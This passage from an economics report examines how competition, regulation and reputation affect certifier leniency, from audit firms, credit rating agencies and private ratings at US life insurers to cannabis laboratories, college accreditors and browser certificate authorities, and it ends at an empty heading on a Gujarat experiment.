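Researchers rarely see a large audit firm enter the market, since the number of leading international firms has fallen from eight in the 1980s to four. Most studies instead compare places where a few firms do nearly all the audits with places where the work is spread more evenly.

Newton, Wang and Wilkins (*Does a Lack of Choice Lead to Lower Quality?*, 2013) compared American metropolitan areas and found that companies were more likely to restate their accounts where auditors faced more competition. This fits the later finding by Newton and other colleagues that companies shopped more for opinions on internal controls in cities with more competition among auditors.

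Boone, Khurana and Raman (2012) found the reverse in *Audit Market Concentration and Auditor Tolerance for Earnings Management*. In markets dominated by fewer auditors, auditors were more tolerant of clients that used accounting judgements to reach the profit analysts had forecast. Auditors may put in less effort when they face little competition.

These studies measure different failures, since an aggressive but permissible estimate may never lead to a restatement. Concentration can also mean different things. *Does Audit Market Concentration Harm the Quality of Audited Earnings?* (Francis, Michas and Seavey, 2013) compared 42 countries and found better earnings quality where the Big Four together had a larger market share, but worse quality where one or two of the four dominated the others. Concentration rises both when large auditors replace small ones and when rivalry among the large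 ones falls, and these two changes seem to have opposite effects on quality.

Audit quality may also affect competition, because a good auditor can win clients and so make its market more concentrated. The audit evidence doesn't support a general rule that more competitors make auditors stricter or more lenient.

### What decides the direction

These markets differ most clearly in whether the client needs to convince anyone. An insurer selling to companies gains from a certificate that sceptical brokers respect, so S&P could compete by being strict, whereas a motorist gains nothing from a strict test. Bond issuers fall between the two, because investors care about default but many also need bonds with a particular grade, whatever they believe about the bonds themselves.

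Even a client that has to convince someone will choose a lenient certifier if the people relying on the certificate can't tell strict certifiers from lax ones. Lerner and Tirole's floor then disappears, which is probably part of why structured products did worse than corporate bonds. This also suggests letting in new certifiers is riskier when their standards are hard to compare with those of existing certifiers.

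Whether the new certifier's certificate adds to the old one or replaces it may matter nearly as much. S&P's insurance ratings supplemented A.M. Best's, so insurers had a reason to buy one only if they could gain from a second opinion. A car needs to pass only one inspection, so a new garage can win business only by taking it from another. Fitch's ratings sometimes added to existing ratings and sometimes replaced them, which may be one reason the evidence on Fitch is so hard to interpret.

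Becker and Milbourn point to stock analysts as a group for whom competition has worked well, and Hong and Kacperczyk (2010) found positive effects there. Investors, rather than the companies covered, indirectly pay for analysts' research, so a rival has less reason to flatter those companies. The entry of a rating agency paid by investors likewise seems to have made S&P stricter. Analysts also make short-term forecasts that anyone can soon check, whereas a bond may not mature until ten or twenty years after an agency first rates it.

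No study has varied these conditions one at a time, and the markets differ in many other ways. There is most reason to expect harm where several of the conditions occur together, as in vehicle testing, where the client wants only the pass, one certificate is enough, and the people who breathe the exhaust have no say in the choice of garage.

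## When the law requires the certificate

The law requires motorists to pass an emissions test, whether or not anyone trusts the garage. Makers of medical devices need a certificate to sell in Europe, and some AI bills would give certified developers legal protection. When a rule attaches a benefit to a certificate, the certificate has value apart from any information it provides. The legal scholar Frank Partnoy called this value a regulatory licence. Clients will pay for an uninformative certificate as long as it satisfies the rule, so a certifier can earn its fee without being accurate.

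In Lizzeri's model, the single certifier also sold certificates that gave buyers no information, but a rival that revealed more could take its clients. Competition is a much weaker remedy when the law requires a certificate, because a client that only wants to satisfy the rule gains nothing by moving to a certifier that reveals more.

Reason Foundation's *Unfinished Business* describes how credit ratings acquired this value. US regulators used them to set capital requirements for securities dealers in 1975, and by the end of the century ratings appeared in hundreds of rules on securities, pensions, banking, property and insurance. Around 2010, according to Bongaerts and colleagues, a US life insurer had to hold more than three times as much capital against a BB bond (junk) as against a BBB bond (investment grade).

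### When an agency stops investigating

*Rating Agencies in the Face of Regulation* (Opp, Opp and Harris, 2013) models how a rating agency's effort changes when regulation gives highly rated bonds an advantage, such as a lower capital requirement for whoever holds them. The model has a single agency, which has to spend money to find out which issuers are sound, and investors who understand how the agency behaves.

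In a simplified version with invented numbers, the agency has 100 bonds to rate. If sold, 60 will create $10,000 of value each and 40 will destroy $20,000 each. Finding out which is which costs $2,000 per bond. The agency charges a fee equal to the full gain from a top grade, including the regulatory advantage.

| Regulatory advantage of a top grade, per bond | Agency's profit if it investigates and gives top grades only to good bonds | Agency's profit if it gives every bond a top grade without looking |
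|---|---|---|
| $0 | $400,000 | $0 |
| $10,000 | $1,000,000 | $800,000 |
| $15,000 | $1,300,000 | $1,300,000 |
| $20,000 | $1,600,000 | $1,800,000 |

Without a regulatory advantage, nobody would pay for a grade that every bond gets, because the average bond loses $2,000. If the grade brings an advantage of $20,000, investors will buy the average bond even though they know the grade carries no information about its quality. In this example, the agency stops gathering information once the advantage exceeds $15,000.

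If research costs $4,000 per bond instead of $2,000, the threshold falls to $10,000. Empty ratings should therefore appear first in complicated products, which cost more to analyse. Opp, Opp and Harris find that below the threshold, regulation can make ratings more or less informative, depending partly on the mix of good and bad issuers, but it always increases the number of highly rated bonds.

The agency in this model has no rivals, so limiting the number of certifiers would not solve the problem. Competition could still make it worse, because an agency that kept investigating out of professional pride would lose the 40 bad issuers to one that didn't. The problem also arises even if no investors trust the ratings. It harms the people the rule should protect, such as policyholders whose insurer has too little capital behind its bad bonds.

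### What a rating is worth through regulation alone

A better rating normally lowers a firm's borrowing costs, but this could be because investors learn something from it or because it helps them meet a rule. To separate the two explanations, researchers need a rating that gains legal force while the information in it stays the same.

Kisgen and Strahan (2010), in *Do Regulations Based on Credit Ratings Affect a Firm's Cost of Capital?*, found such a case. DBRS was already rating firms when the SEC recognised it in February 2003, which made its ratings count under US investment rules. Bond yields then moved in the direction implied by how the DBRS rating compared with those of agencies already recognised. A DBRS rating one notch higher cut a firm's cost of debt by 0.39 of a percentage point, or $390,000 a year on $100 million of borrowing.

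The effect of recognition on yields came from bonds that DBRS rated more favourably than the other agencies did. This is what we would expect if investors mainly wanted a rating they could use to satisfy a rule. If recognition had also persuaded them that DBRS was a good judge of credit, its harsher ratings should have raised yields too.

Bongaerts and colleagues studied a similar effect for large US corporate bonds between 2000 and 2008. Nearly all of these bonds had ratings from S&P and Moody's, and some issuers added one from Fitch. Under the usual rule, the lower rating counted when a bond had two ratings and the middle one counted when it had three, so adding a third could not lower the rating that counted. If S&P rated a bond BBB-minus and Moody's rated it BB-plus, the bond counted as junk. A BBB-minus from Fitch would make it investment grade, while a BB from Fitch would leave it as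 junk.

About a quarter of the Fitch ratings that issuers added improved a bond's regulatory rating. When Fitch's rating could decide whether a bond counted as investment grade, yields fell if the rating was investment grade and didn't change if it was lower. The difference was about 0.40 percentage points, or $2 million a year on a $500 million bond. Away from the investment-grade boundary, Fitch's ratings had no clear relation to yields. They also didn't help predict default over the following year beyond what S&P's and Moody's ratings already predicted.

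Fitch tended to rate bonds more optimistically than the other two agencies, especially when its rating could decide whether a bond counted as investment grade. This suggests some shopping for ratings near that boundary, though issuers chose when to hire Fitch, and Bongaerts and colleagues had to use statistical controls to account for that. They also doubt that an agency could sell ratings forever without doing research, because its view of what counts as investment grade would lose credibility in the long run. This limits the argument of Opp, Opp and Harris only if the regulator eventually stops accepting ratings that investors no longer believe.

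### Taking ratings out of federal rules

The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 required US federal agencies to remove credit ratings from their rules and choose other standards of creditworthiness. Bank regulators did so in their 2013 capital rules, and the SEC removed the rating requirement for money-market funds in 2015.

The substitutes also have drawbacks. Under the standard US capital rule, a bank holds the same capital against a loan to a strong company as against one to a weak company. Nobody then has a reason to inflate a rating, but the rule also removes the bank's regulatory reason to prefer the safer borrower. Regulation below the threshold can make ratings more informative, so removing it could sometimes leave investors with worse ratings.

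Dodd-Frank also left many other uses of ratings in place. Bond indexes, investment funds' charters and private lending contracts often refer to them. State insurance regulators, whom the federal instruction didn't bind, rely heavily on ratings. Sonnichsen, Oppenheim and Dunne (2026), in *How Insurance Regulators Ensure Insurers Have Enough Money to Pay Claims*, explain that using ratings lets regulators concentrate on checking them instead of modelling every investment themselves. All three authors work for the National Association of Insurance Commissioners (NAIC), through which the states coordinate their rules.

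After the housing crash, state regulators stopped using ratings to set capital requirements for mortgage securities and began using outside estimates of expected losses. They kept ratings for most other bonds. Hanley and Nikolova (2013) examine the change in *Rethinking the Use of Credit Ratings in Capital Regulations*.

### Private ratings at life insurers

Since 2004, a bond with an accepted rating has usually received the equivalent NAIC grade automatically, and that grade determines how much capital the insurer must hold. Mayer Brown's *NAIC Credit Rating Provider (E) Working Group Moves Toward Adoption* (2026) reports that more than 152,000 securities were graded this way in 2024. The NAIC accepts any agency that the SEC recognises.

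The required rating can be a private letter rating, which only the issuer and selected investors see. Swedroe's *Private Ratings, Hidden Risks* reports that US life insurers' holdings of privately rated bonds grew from $46 billion in 2018 to $481 billion in 2025, or from 1.5% to 12.2% of their bond portfolios. S&P, Moody's and Fitch dominate public ratings, but three smaller agencies (KBRA, DBRS and Egan-Jones) supply about 86% of the private ratings by value.

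The NAIC's Securities Valuation Office grades bonds that lack an accepted rating. In 2023 its analysts looked at 109 securities that had moved from the office's assessment to a private rating. Nearly all the private ratings were higher, by an average of 2.74 notches. The DESK's *Rules & Ratings* reports that the gap was 3.01 notches for small agencies and 1.9 for large ones.

These 109 securities aren't a fair sample of private ratings. An insurer whose security got a harsh grade from the NAIC's office has little reason to replace that grade unless the new rating is better, so the comparison would show a gap even if the agencies honestly disagreed with the office. The office might also be too cautious. But selection by insurers doesn't readily explain why the gap was a notch wider at the small agencies.

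In October 2025 the Bank for International Settlements, which central banks own, warned that ratings on insurers' private loans may have been systematically inflated. It linked this to a growing risk of forced sales in a crisis (Harris and Healy, 2025, *BIS flags risk of inflated private loan credit ratings*). In *Rating Without Market Discipline* (June 2026), Li, Oh and Ricciardi of Columbia Business School studied about 650 life insurers from 2018 to 2025. They found that privately rated bonds were about twice as likely as publicly rated bonds with the same grade to be written down within a year because of lasting credit losses. They estimate that private ratings understate risk by 2.5 to 3.3 notches.

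### The agencies' and insurers' reply

Cox, Giacone and Halverstadt (2026), of KBRA, published a detailed reply within days. They argue that a write-down is an accounting decision, not a default, and that the study counts a loss of one dollar the same as a loss of millions. They also say that the strongest results come from junk bonds, which make up only about 10% of privately rated holdings. The data don't identify which agency issued each rating, so they can't show that any particular agency is lenient.

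KBRA adds that the sums are small. Using the study's own assumptions, it calculates that life insurers would need about $4 billion more capital, roughly 0.5% of what they have now. The industry's average ratio of capital to the regulatory minimum would fall from 868% to 830%. Swedroe gives a cumulative shortfall of $22.6 billion over five years, but capital that an insurer holds this year is still available next year, so adding up the years exaggerates the problem. KBRA has a commercial interest here, though its arithmetic looks right.

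However, the industry average is a poor guide to the insurers most at risk. Swedroe reports that the share of bonds with private ratings is about 10 percentage points above that average at insurers owned by private equity firms. S&P Global (2026) reports that many small insurers hold almost no privately rated bonds.

Private Equity Wire reports that insurers and industry groups defend private credit as a strategy that firms have managed successfully for decades. Users of private ratings also say they want confidentiality, because a private borrower may not want its finances published.

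### Defaults, yields and the capital rule

Drexler and Polacek (2026), of the Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago, answer some of these objections in *Market Knows Best*. They studied bonds that life insurers bought from 2020 to 2025. They measured default by the lowest NAIC grade, which covers bonds in or close to default, rather than by write-downs.

Privately rated bonds were 0.5 percentage points more likely to default than comparable public ones, a gap equivalent to about one notch. In the better-rated half of the sample, the gap was 1.3 percentage points, or about three notches. This conflicts with KBRA's view that the evidence of a problem mostly concerns junk bonds. Only 64 privately rated bonds defaulted, so a few more or fewer defaults in either group could change these results.

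Investors demanded an extra 1.26 percentage points of yield on privately rated bonds, but Drexler and Polacek warn against attributing all of that to inflated ratings, because these bonds are also harder to sell. An insurer selling an entire issue would have to offer the buyer about half a percentage point more in yield than on a similar public bond. Ratings measure only the risk of default, so an agency isn't being lenient when it ignores how hard a bond is to sell.

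The difference in defaults almost disappeared once Drexler and Polacek controlled for yields at purchase. The buyers seem to have known that the bonds were riskier than their ratings implied. This resembles the model of Opp, Opp and Harris, in which investors pay for a grade because of how the rules treat it.

The timing also suggests that the rules contribute to insurers' demand for privately rated bonds. In 2017 the NAIC proposed replacing its six broad grades with 20 finer ones, and the change took effect in 2021. It raised capital requirements more for some insurers than for others, and those with larger increases went on to buy more privately rated bonds. If confidentiality were the only attraction, the two groups should have behaved alike. However, the insurers with the largest increases already held the riskier bonds within each of the old grades, so some of them might have moved into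 private credit anyway.

According to Drexler and Polacek, investors pay for these ratings, and earlier research had generally found investor-paid ratings to be stricter. But an insurer that can hold less capital when its bonds are rated highly wants high ratings, much as an issuer does. The regulator and the policyholders rely on the rating but don't choose the agency.

### The power to challenge a rating

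The NAIC now requires insurers to submit the rating agency's written reasoning for any bond rated privately. Since 2024, an insurer that can't provide it has had to treat the bond as if it were rated CCC, far below investment grade.

The NAIC's staff can also challenge individual ratings. The power was due to start in January 2026, but the computer systems weren't ready, and Mondaq's *NAIC Financial Condition (E) Committee Approves RBC Changes* (2026) reported in July that it was now in operation. Sonnichsen and colleagues set out the procedure:

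1. Staff flag a rating that looks unreasonable, and a committee of the valuation office decides whether to put the bond under review.
2. Insurers that hold the bond have 45 days to send information, with a possible extension of another 45.
3. The office makes its own assessment. It can ask for the rating's removal only if the two differ by at least three notches.
4. A group of state regulators hears both sides and votes.

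The three-notch test is demanding enough that the average gap in the NAIC's 2023 comparison would not have met it. An insurer that loses can also use another agency's rating of the same bond, if one exists, so it has a reason to keep a second favorable rating in reserve. Regulators expect to use the power only in the most egregious cases, so it may work mainly as a deterrent.

A broader plan would have the NAIC check the agencies themselves by comparing their past ratings with results and reviewing their methods. *Insurers, rating firms push back on NAIC credit rating oversight plan* (Hilton, 2026) reports that regulators received about 90 pages of objections from insurers, agencies and others. Some critics argued that only the SEC may regulate rating agencies. Jake Garn of the Utah Insurance Department, who chairs the working group, replied that the NAIC would not tell agencies how to rate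 and only wanted to be a better-informed user of ratings. Under the October 2026 draft, current agencies would keep provisional acceptance for three years if they met certain conditions. The group hoped to adopt the plan before the end of the year.

### Cannabis laboratories

US states that allow cannabis sales generally require a licensed laboratory to test products for contaminants, such as mould and pesticides, and for THC, the main intoxicating compound. The producer usually chooses and pays the laboratory. A product must pass the contaminant tests before the producer can sell it, and shoppers will pay more for cannabis with a high THC figure. A lenient laboratory can therefore help the producer both by passing contaminated products and by overstating THC.

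THC figures show the expected bunching. Zoorob (2021), in the *Journal of Cannabis Research*, found that far more products in Washington and Nevada reported THC just above 20% than just below it. That figure is a selling point, though no law sets it as a limit. Growers can breed stronger plants but can hardly control their chemistry precisely enough to land just above a round number.

Jikomes and Zoorob (2018, *Scientific Reports*) had already found that some laboratories in Washington reported systematically higher THC than others for similar products. Different equipment and methods could explain part of the gap. Growers may also submit their best flowers for testing, in which case even an honest laboratory would report a figure too high for the rest of the batch.

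Schwabe and colleagues (2023) bought 23 samples from shops in Colorado and retested them. Around 70% had at least 15% less THC than labeled. The retest works like a back-check, although the sample is small and THC breaks down in storage. None of these studies compares places with many laboratories to places with few, so the evidence that results are inflated is stronger than the evidence that competition is the cause.

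California responded by requiring every laboratory to measure THC by the same method from 2024. Laboratories can no longer attribute high figures to a difference in method, but they can still misreport their results. That year, two California laboratories sued a group of competitors for allegedly winning business by inflating potency figures and passing contaminated products. In 2025 the Massachusetts regulator temporarily suspended a large laboratory for allegedly failing to properly report thousands of mould and yeast results. Contamination is more serious for health than inflated potency, and harder for customers to notice.

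### College accreditors

American colleges need accreditation from a federally recognised body before their students can use federal grants and loans. Many would close without that money. A college pays its accreditor, and since 2020 the large regional accreditors have been free to compete for colleges across the country.

In April 2025 an executive order required the Department of Education to recognise new accreditors and make it easier for colleges to switch, and the department issued simpler procedures the following month. Supporters say established accreditors impose costly requirements with little connection to what students learn and rarely act against colleges with poor results. They have a point, since for decades the regional accreditors faced little competition, yet they seldom removed a college for low graduation rates. New accreditors could in principle attract good colleges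 by requiring better evidence of results.

Critics fear that weak colleges will look for an accreditor with lower standards. Most colleges value accreditation for the access it gives them to federal aid, which is the same whichever recognised accreditor they use. The Accrediting Council for Independent Colleges and Schools had approved many campuses of Corinthian Colleges, a for-profit chain that collapsed in 2015. The US Department of Education withdrew the council's recognition in 2016, restored it in 2018 and withdrew it again in 2022. Federal rules generally stop a college from switching accreditors if it has lost its accreditation or been on probation in the past two years. A college that expects trouble can still leave before its accreditor acts, much like a company that dismisses its auditor before the year ends.

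## When reputation restrains a certifier

Rating agencies and audit firms often say that they avoid leniency because investors and clients would leave if they found out. In the model by Bolton, Freixas and Shapiro, this loss of business costs the certifier a fixed sum. In practice, the loss depends on how much the certifier earns from honest work, how soon anyone discovers the leniency and how many customers then leave.

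### What an exposed certifier would lose

As in Bolton and colleagues' model, a certifier whose client threatens to leave does better by refusing to be lenient if

g < q × L

where g is the gain from leniency, q is the chance that someone exposes it, and L is the future profit the certifier would then lose, in today's money.

Suppose a certifier makes $10 million a year, including $800,000 from a client that will leave unless the certifier is lenient. The certifier values profit a year from now at 90% of profit today, so $1 a year forever, starting now, is worth $10. Keeping the client is therefore worth $8 million. But if the certifier is lenient, there is a 20% chance that this comes out after a year and every customer leaves. That would cost the certifier $90 million in today's terms, so the expected loss is $18 million. The certifier refuses because this is more than the client is worth.

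| Situation | Gain from leniency | Expected loss | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| As above | $8 million | $18 million | Refuse |
| Rivals take two thirds of its other business | $8 million | about $7 million | Give in |
| Exposure takes ten years instead of one | $8 million | $7 million | Give in |
| The client supplies 25% of profit instead of 8% | $25 million | $18 million | Give in |

The second row assumes that rivals take clients without forcing fees down. If rivals instead took no clients but cut the profit on each one by the same proportion, the gain and the loss would both shrink by that proportion, and the certifier would still refuse.

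New rivals can also make reputation more effective, because customers can't punish a certifier if they have nowhere else to go. Baghai and Becker (2016) point out in *Reputation and competition in the credit ratings market* that quality may therefore suffer when there is too much competition or too little. The regulatory licence weakens the punishment further. Jeon and Lovo (2013) note in *Credit Rating Industry* that the main rating agencies remained very powerful after the financial crisis had ruined their reputations.

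### Fees worth protecting

In *Honest Certification and the Threat of Capture*, Strausz (2004) asks how much a certifier must charge to stay honest. In a version with dollar figures, sellers come to market one at a time, each with a good equally likely to be worth any amount from $0 to $100. A seller can buy an honest certificate or offer a bribe for a false one. Buyers learn the true quality after using the good and never again trust a certifier that lied.

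At a fee of $25, sellers with goods worth more than $50 buy an honest certificate. The rest sell without one for $25, the average value of their goods. The owner of a worthless good could get $100 with a false certificate, so it would pay a bribe of up to $75. The certifier stays honest if

D × (f − c) × δ/(1 − δ) ≥ λ × (100 − f)

f is the fee, c is the cost of an inspection, D is the share of sellers who buy a certificate, and δ is today's value of a dollar earned from the next seller. The left side is the certifier's future profit from staying honest, and the right side is the largest bribe. λ is what a dollar of bribe is worth to the certifier, which may be less than a dollar if the bribe is indirect, such as extra consulting work.

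If inspections cost nothing and bribes are as good as cash, different fees give these results:

| Fee | Sellers who buy | Average honest income per seller | Largest bribe | Bribe as a multiple of that income |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $10 | 80% | $8.00 | $90 | 11.3 |
| $25 | 50% | $12.50 | $75 | 6.0 |
| $29 | 42% | $12.18 | $71 | 5.8 |
| $40 | 20% | $8.00 | $60 | 7.5 |

A certifier that charges $10 has little future income to lose by taking a bribe. A monopolist that buyers trusted unconditionally would charge $25, the fee that brings in the most money. But raising the fee slightly above $25 reduces the bribe by more than it reduces honest income, so a certifier that cares little about the future may have to charge more than $25 before buyers can trust it.

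If two certifiers each charged $25 and shared the sellers equally, each would have half as much honest income to lose by taking the same bribe. Strausz concludes that price competition would end with one honest certifier serving the whole market, at the lowest fee buyers find credible. Standards don't fall in this model because buyers don't trust a certifier that charges less. This result depends on buyers seeing the fee and caring what it implies. Gujarat's underpriced pollution auditors still found work, presumably because factories needed a report for the regulator and had no buyer to convince.

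The model also explains why sellers use an outside certifier instead of building their own reputations. A seller who comes to market once every ten periods would have to value next period's income at 96% of today's to stay honest. A certifier serving all ten such sellers would have to value it at only about 85%, because taking a bribe from one would lose it the business of all ten. This advantage disappears if a single bank controls most of the deals.

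Strausz applies the argument to the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which restricted the consulting that audit firms can sell to their audit clients. This was meant to make auditors more independent, but Strausz warns that it also reduced the future income they would lose by being dishonest. That is true, but consulting fees also increase the income that a client can threaten to withdraw. In India, rating agencies gave better ratings to companies that bought more of their other services, which suggests that this threat can outweigh the incentive to stay honest.

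### Complex products and booms

Mathis, McAndrews and Rochet (2009), in *Rating the raters*, found that reputation keeps a rating agency honest only if enough of its income comes from sources other than complex products. When too much of its income comes from them, the agency is sometimes too lax, and it inflates its ratings every time once its reputation is good enough.

Jeon and Lovo explain why the agency in this model behaves worst when its reputation is best. It earns a fee only for a high rating, because a project with a low one doesn't go ahead. Investors pay more for a product with a high rating from an agency they trust, so a better reputation lets the agency charge more for that rating and increases the temptation to sell it. Income from simpler products gives the agency something to lose without adding to that temptation.

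Moody's record fits the prediction. Money and Banking's *Credit ratings and conflicts of interest* summarises Cornaggia and colleagues' study of the agency's ratings from 1980 to 2010. Structured products were its largest source of revenue between 2000 and 2008, and they defaulted unusually often at every rating level. Bonds issued by public bodies consistently brought in the least revenue and defaulted much less often. But the comparison covers only a few kinds of product, and a bad housing model could also explain much of the difference.

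An agency can also become less accurate without deliberately inflating its ratings. *Ratings Quality over the Business Cycle* (Bar-Isaac and Shapiro, 2010) models an agency that chooses how much to spend on analysts. Better analysts are less likely to mistake a bad investment for a good one, and investors abandon the agency if an investment it rated as good defaults.

In a boom, fees are higher, fewer investments are bad, and the bad ones default less often. Good analysts also cost more because banks are trying to hire them. Each change gives a rating agency a reason to spend less on accuracy. Bar-Isaac and Shapiro cite press reports that banks such as Goldman Sachs offered rating analysts million-dollar pay packages at the height of the mortgage boom. They also cite an October 2006 email in which an S&P employee complained of severe understaffing and feared a "downward spiral" in morale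 and analytical quality.

If the agency expects a recession soon, its future profits look small and it has more reason to exploit its reputation while business is good. If it expects the boom to last, it has more to protect, so the fall in accuracy may be smaller. The main result still holds when a second agency enters, although each agency then has an extra reason to be accurate, because it might outlast its rival and have the market to itself. An agency is less likely to outlast a careful rival, so one agency's caution can lead the other to spend less on accuracy.

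The looser standards that Ashcraft and colleagues found late in the mortgage boom fit this model, and so does Griffin and Tang's finding that upward adjustments to CDO ratings grew substantially from 2003 to 2007. Neither result shows how much was due to underspending on analysts and how much to deliberate inflation.

### A reputation for being friendly to clients

Certifiers also have a reputation among the firms that hire them. In *Two-Sided Reputation in Certification Markets*, a middling reputation is the most profitable because accuracy attracts good sellers but can repel weak ones. A certifier that seems too strict therefore reduces its accuracy to attract weak sellers.

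The certifier in this model collects its fee in advance, whether or not the product passes. It becomes lenient only to attract future customers, so charging up front wouldn't prevent leniency. Mark Froeba, a former senior vice-president at Moody's, described a deliberate effort there to replace a culture of getting the rating right with one that was "supposed to be 'business-friendly'".

Buyers may not find out that a certifier is lenient. Jeon and Lovo describe a model by Frenkel in which issuers know the quality of their own products, so they can spot leniency that investors miss. A rating agency can then become known among issuers as generous while investors still think it is accurate.

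### Audit clients that left

Arthur Andersen, the auditor of Enron, is the usual example of a certifier that collapsed because its clients left. Skinner and Srinivasan (2012), in *Audit Quality and Auditor Reputation*, report that Andersen paid $27 million to settle cases over its audits of Waste Management, $110 million over Sunbeam and $217 million over the Baptist Foundation of Arizona. Andersen began to lose clients in 2000 and early 2001, before Enron's problems came to light. Prosecutors indicted the firm in March 2002 for destroying Enron documents, its remaining clients left in large numbers, and it stopped auditing public companies that August.

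Those departures don't isolate the effect of reputation. After the indictment, clients had to leave a firm that might soon close, even if they thought its audits were good. Lawsuits had also used up money that investors might have hoped to claim if another audit failed.

Andersen also shows that a firm can be lenient even when it has a lot to lose. Enron paid it about $52 million in 2000, less than 1% of its worldwide revenue, so the firm as a whole had good reason to refuse any favour that risked its reputation. But Enron mattered far more to the partners and the Houston office that served it, and they made many of the decisions.

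Japan offers a cleaner test, because investors there could rarely sue an auditor. ChuoAoyama, PwC's Japanese affiliate and one of the country's largest audit firms, had approved the accounts of the cosmetics company Kanebo, which overstated its income by about 200 billion yen ($1.9 billion) over five years. Three ChuoAoyama auditors faced criminal charges and pleaded guilty, and in May 2006 the regulator ordered the firm to suspend most of its work for two months from July.

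Skinner and Srinivasan found that about a quarter of ChuoAoyama's clients left for good soon after the announcement. Larger companies and those with more room to grow, which most need credible accounts, were more likely to leave. None of the partners who had signed the departing clients' audits signed for them at the new firm, so the companies weren't just following people they knew. Most observers didn't expect ChuoAoyama to close, either. It closed in 2007, after irregularities emerged at another client, Nikko Cordial.

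About 50 of the departing clients stayed within the PwC network by moving to Aarata, a smaller firm that PwC had set up as its higher-quality Japanese affiliate. The suspension also forced many clients to make other arrangements, which probably made it easier for them to leave permanently. The punishment came late, after ChuoAoyama or its predecessor had already been involved in three other accounting scandals.

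Numata and Takeda (2010), in *Stock market reactions to audit failure in Japan*, found that the shares of ChuoAoyama's clients fell significantly on news of its poor audits. Shares of the other large auditors' clients fell by less. Skinner and Srinivasan found only a small decline for ChuoAoyama's clients, but the news came out over such a long period that any effect was hard to measure.

Losing a quarter of its customers seriously hurts an audit firm, but the risk of this may not be enough to keep it honest. If the certifier in the first example stood to lose a quarter of its profit instead of all of it, its expected loss would be $4.5 million, and it would give in to a client worth $8 million.

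Evidence from Germany shows a weaker effect. KPMG had audited ComROAD, a technology company that had invented most of its sales. German auditors had substantial protection from shareholders' lawsuits at the time. Weber, Willenborg and Zhang (2008), in *Does Auditor Reputation Matter?*, found that shares in KPMG's other clients fell by 3% relative to the market around the main revelations, which suggests that investors cared about its reputation. More clients than usual dropped KPMG that year, but they were mostly small, recently listed companies like ComROAD, and the larger clients mostly stayed.

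### How S&P recovered lost business

A certifier that has lost its reputation has less to protect, so punishment may make it more lenient. Baghai and Becker studied an example in fusion deals, which are commercial mortgage securities that combine a few large loans with many small ones.

In July 2011, after questions from investors, S&P discovered it had been using inconsistent calculations for these deals. It withdrew its preliminary ratings from a $1.5 billion Goldman Sachs security that was about to close, which delayed the deal for weeks and angered banks and investors. S&P then got no fusion work for more than a year. It published new rating criteria in September 2012, which some investors considered lenient, and banks began to hire it again. For its first new deal, JP Morgan also hired three other agencies, which some investors took as an attempt to calm worries about S&P.

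Baghai and Becker compared S&P's ratings with those of Moody's and Fitch on the same slices of the same deals. Between 2008 and July 2011, the agencies agreed on every slice. Afterwards, S&P's ratings were about 0.1 of a notch higher on average, and 0.2 to 0.3 of a notch higher excluding slices that every agency rated AAA. The gap appeared in large deals and deals from the biggest issuers, but not in smaller ones. It also didn't appear in other commercial mortgage securities, where S&P hadn't been shut out.

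S&P recovered some, but not all, of its lost market share. Baghai and Becker acknowledge that the generous ratings may not have been the only reason, since S&P might also have cut its prices. The rating inflation was also small. Still, the comparison within each slice rules out the possibility that S&P simply rated better deals, and the pattern across deals is what we would expect from an agency trying to win back its most valuable clients.

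It is also unclear whether customers were punishing the inconsistency in S&P's calculations or S&P's response to it. The old calculations had tended to favour issuers, but S&P lost the business only after it admitted the inconsistency and held up a deal. If it had kept quiet, it might have lost nothing, which gives other agencies a reason to hide their mistakes.

### Too few firms to lose another

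Andersen's collapse left four large international audit firms, and authorities have been wary of losing another. In 2005 KPMG admitted to the US Justice Department that it had helped clients evade tax through fraudulent shelters. The department agreed not to prosecute the firm if it paid $456 million and carried out promised reforms. A conviction could have left large companies with only three audit firms to choose from, or fewer if one of them was already their consultant.

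Scholl, in *Don't let independent AI audits provide a false sense of safety*, argues that governments have avoided destroying large accounting firms because of this concern. Smaller firms can also receive small penalties. Scholl cites the accountants of the failed cryptocurrency exchange FTX, who were fined $745,000.

Japan's regulator began ChuoAoyama's suspension only after the season of annual reports and shareholder meetings, and the accountants' professional body discouraged other firms from poaching its clients. Both steps protected companies that needed an audit, but they also reduced the harm the firm suffered from being exposed. Murase, Numata and Takeda found in *Reputation of Low-Quality Big 4 and Non-Big 4 Auditors* that auditors became less sensitive to reputation after ChuoAoyama collapsed. One possible reason is that the surviving large firms knew their clients had fewer alternatives.

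If an audit firm expects the authorities to avoid punishments that would put it out of business, L in the inequality is smaller, and the firm has less reason to refuse a valuable client. Concentration can therefore give a firm large profits to protect while making it unlikely to lose them.

### Browsers and certificate authorities

In web security, the threat can be made credible. When someone visits a secure website, the browser checks a digital certificate, issued by a company called a certificate authority, to confirm that the connection is to the site named in the address bar. The website's owner chooses the authority and often pays it, while visitors rely on the certificate without knowing who issued it.

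Google, Apple, Mozilla and Microsoft each decide which certificate authorities their browsers and other software will trust, so visitors to a site don't have to judge the authorities themselves. If Chrome stops accepting an authority's certificates, most visitors to a site that uses them will see a security warning, so the authority's customers have to switch to another authority.

In 2011 hackers used the systems of DigiNotar, a Dutch certificate authority, to issue false certificates. Browsers stopped trusting DigiNotar's certificates, and it went bankrupt within weeks. In 2017 Google announced that Chrome would gradually stop trusting certificates from Symantec, one of the largest authorities, citing repeated failures to issue them properly. Symantec sold the business to a competitor, DigiCert, that year. In June 2024 Google announced that Chrome would stop accepting new certificates from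 Entrust, after a series of failures and broken promises to improve. Entrust had been slow to cancel faulty certificates, partly to spare its customers disruption, which is close to catering. It has since sold its public certificate business. In 2025 Google took the same step against Chunghwa Telecom of Taiwan and Netlock of Hungary.

Errors are also more likely to come to light here than in auditing, because authorities must record new certificates in public logs for Chrome to accept them, and outside researchers can search those logs. In the Entrust case, Google rejected only certificates issued after a set date. Websites could keep their existing ones until they expired, which gave them time to find another authority. A browser maker can therefore remove a large certifier without cutting off everyone who depends on it, whereas a company that loses its auditor just before its accounts are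 due may have trouble finding another.

The arrangement relies on browser makers using their power fairly. Google runs its own certificate authority, so it sometimes judges its competitors.

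## Taking the choice of certifier away from the firm

Under mandated assignment, a regulator, a lottery or a fixed rule picks the certifier, and the firm must accept the choice. The firm can't shop around, and the certifier can't win or keep the client by being lenient. This removes much of what a certifier gains from leniency, whereas the threat of a ruined reputation adds a penalty for it. Critics reply that an assigned certifier may not know the business, that certifiers with guaranteed work may do less work and charge more, and that firms will start lobbying whoever does the assigning. The most thorough test of mandated assignment so far took place in western India.

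### The Gujarat experiment

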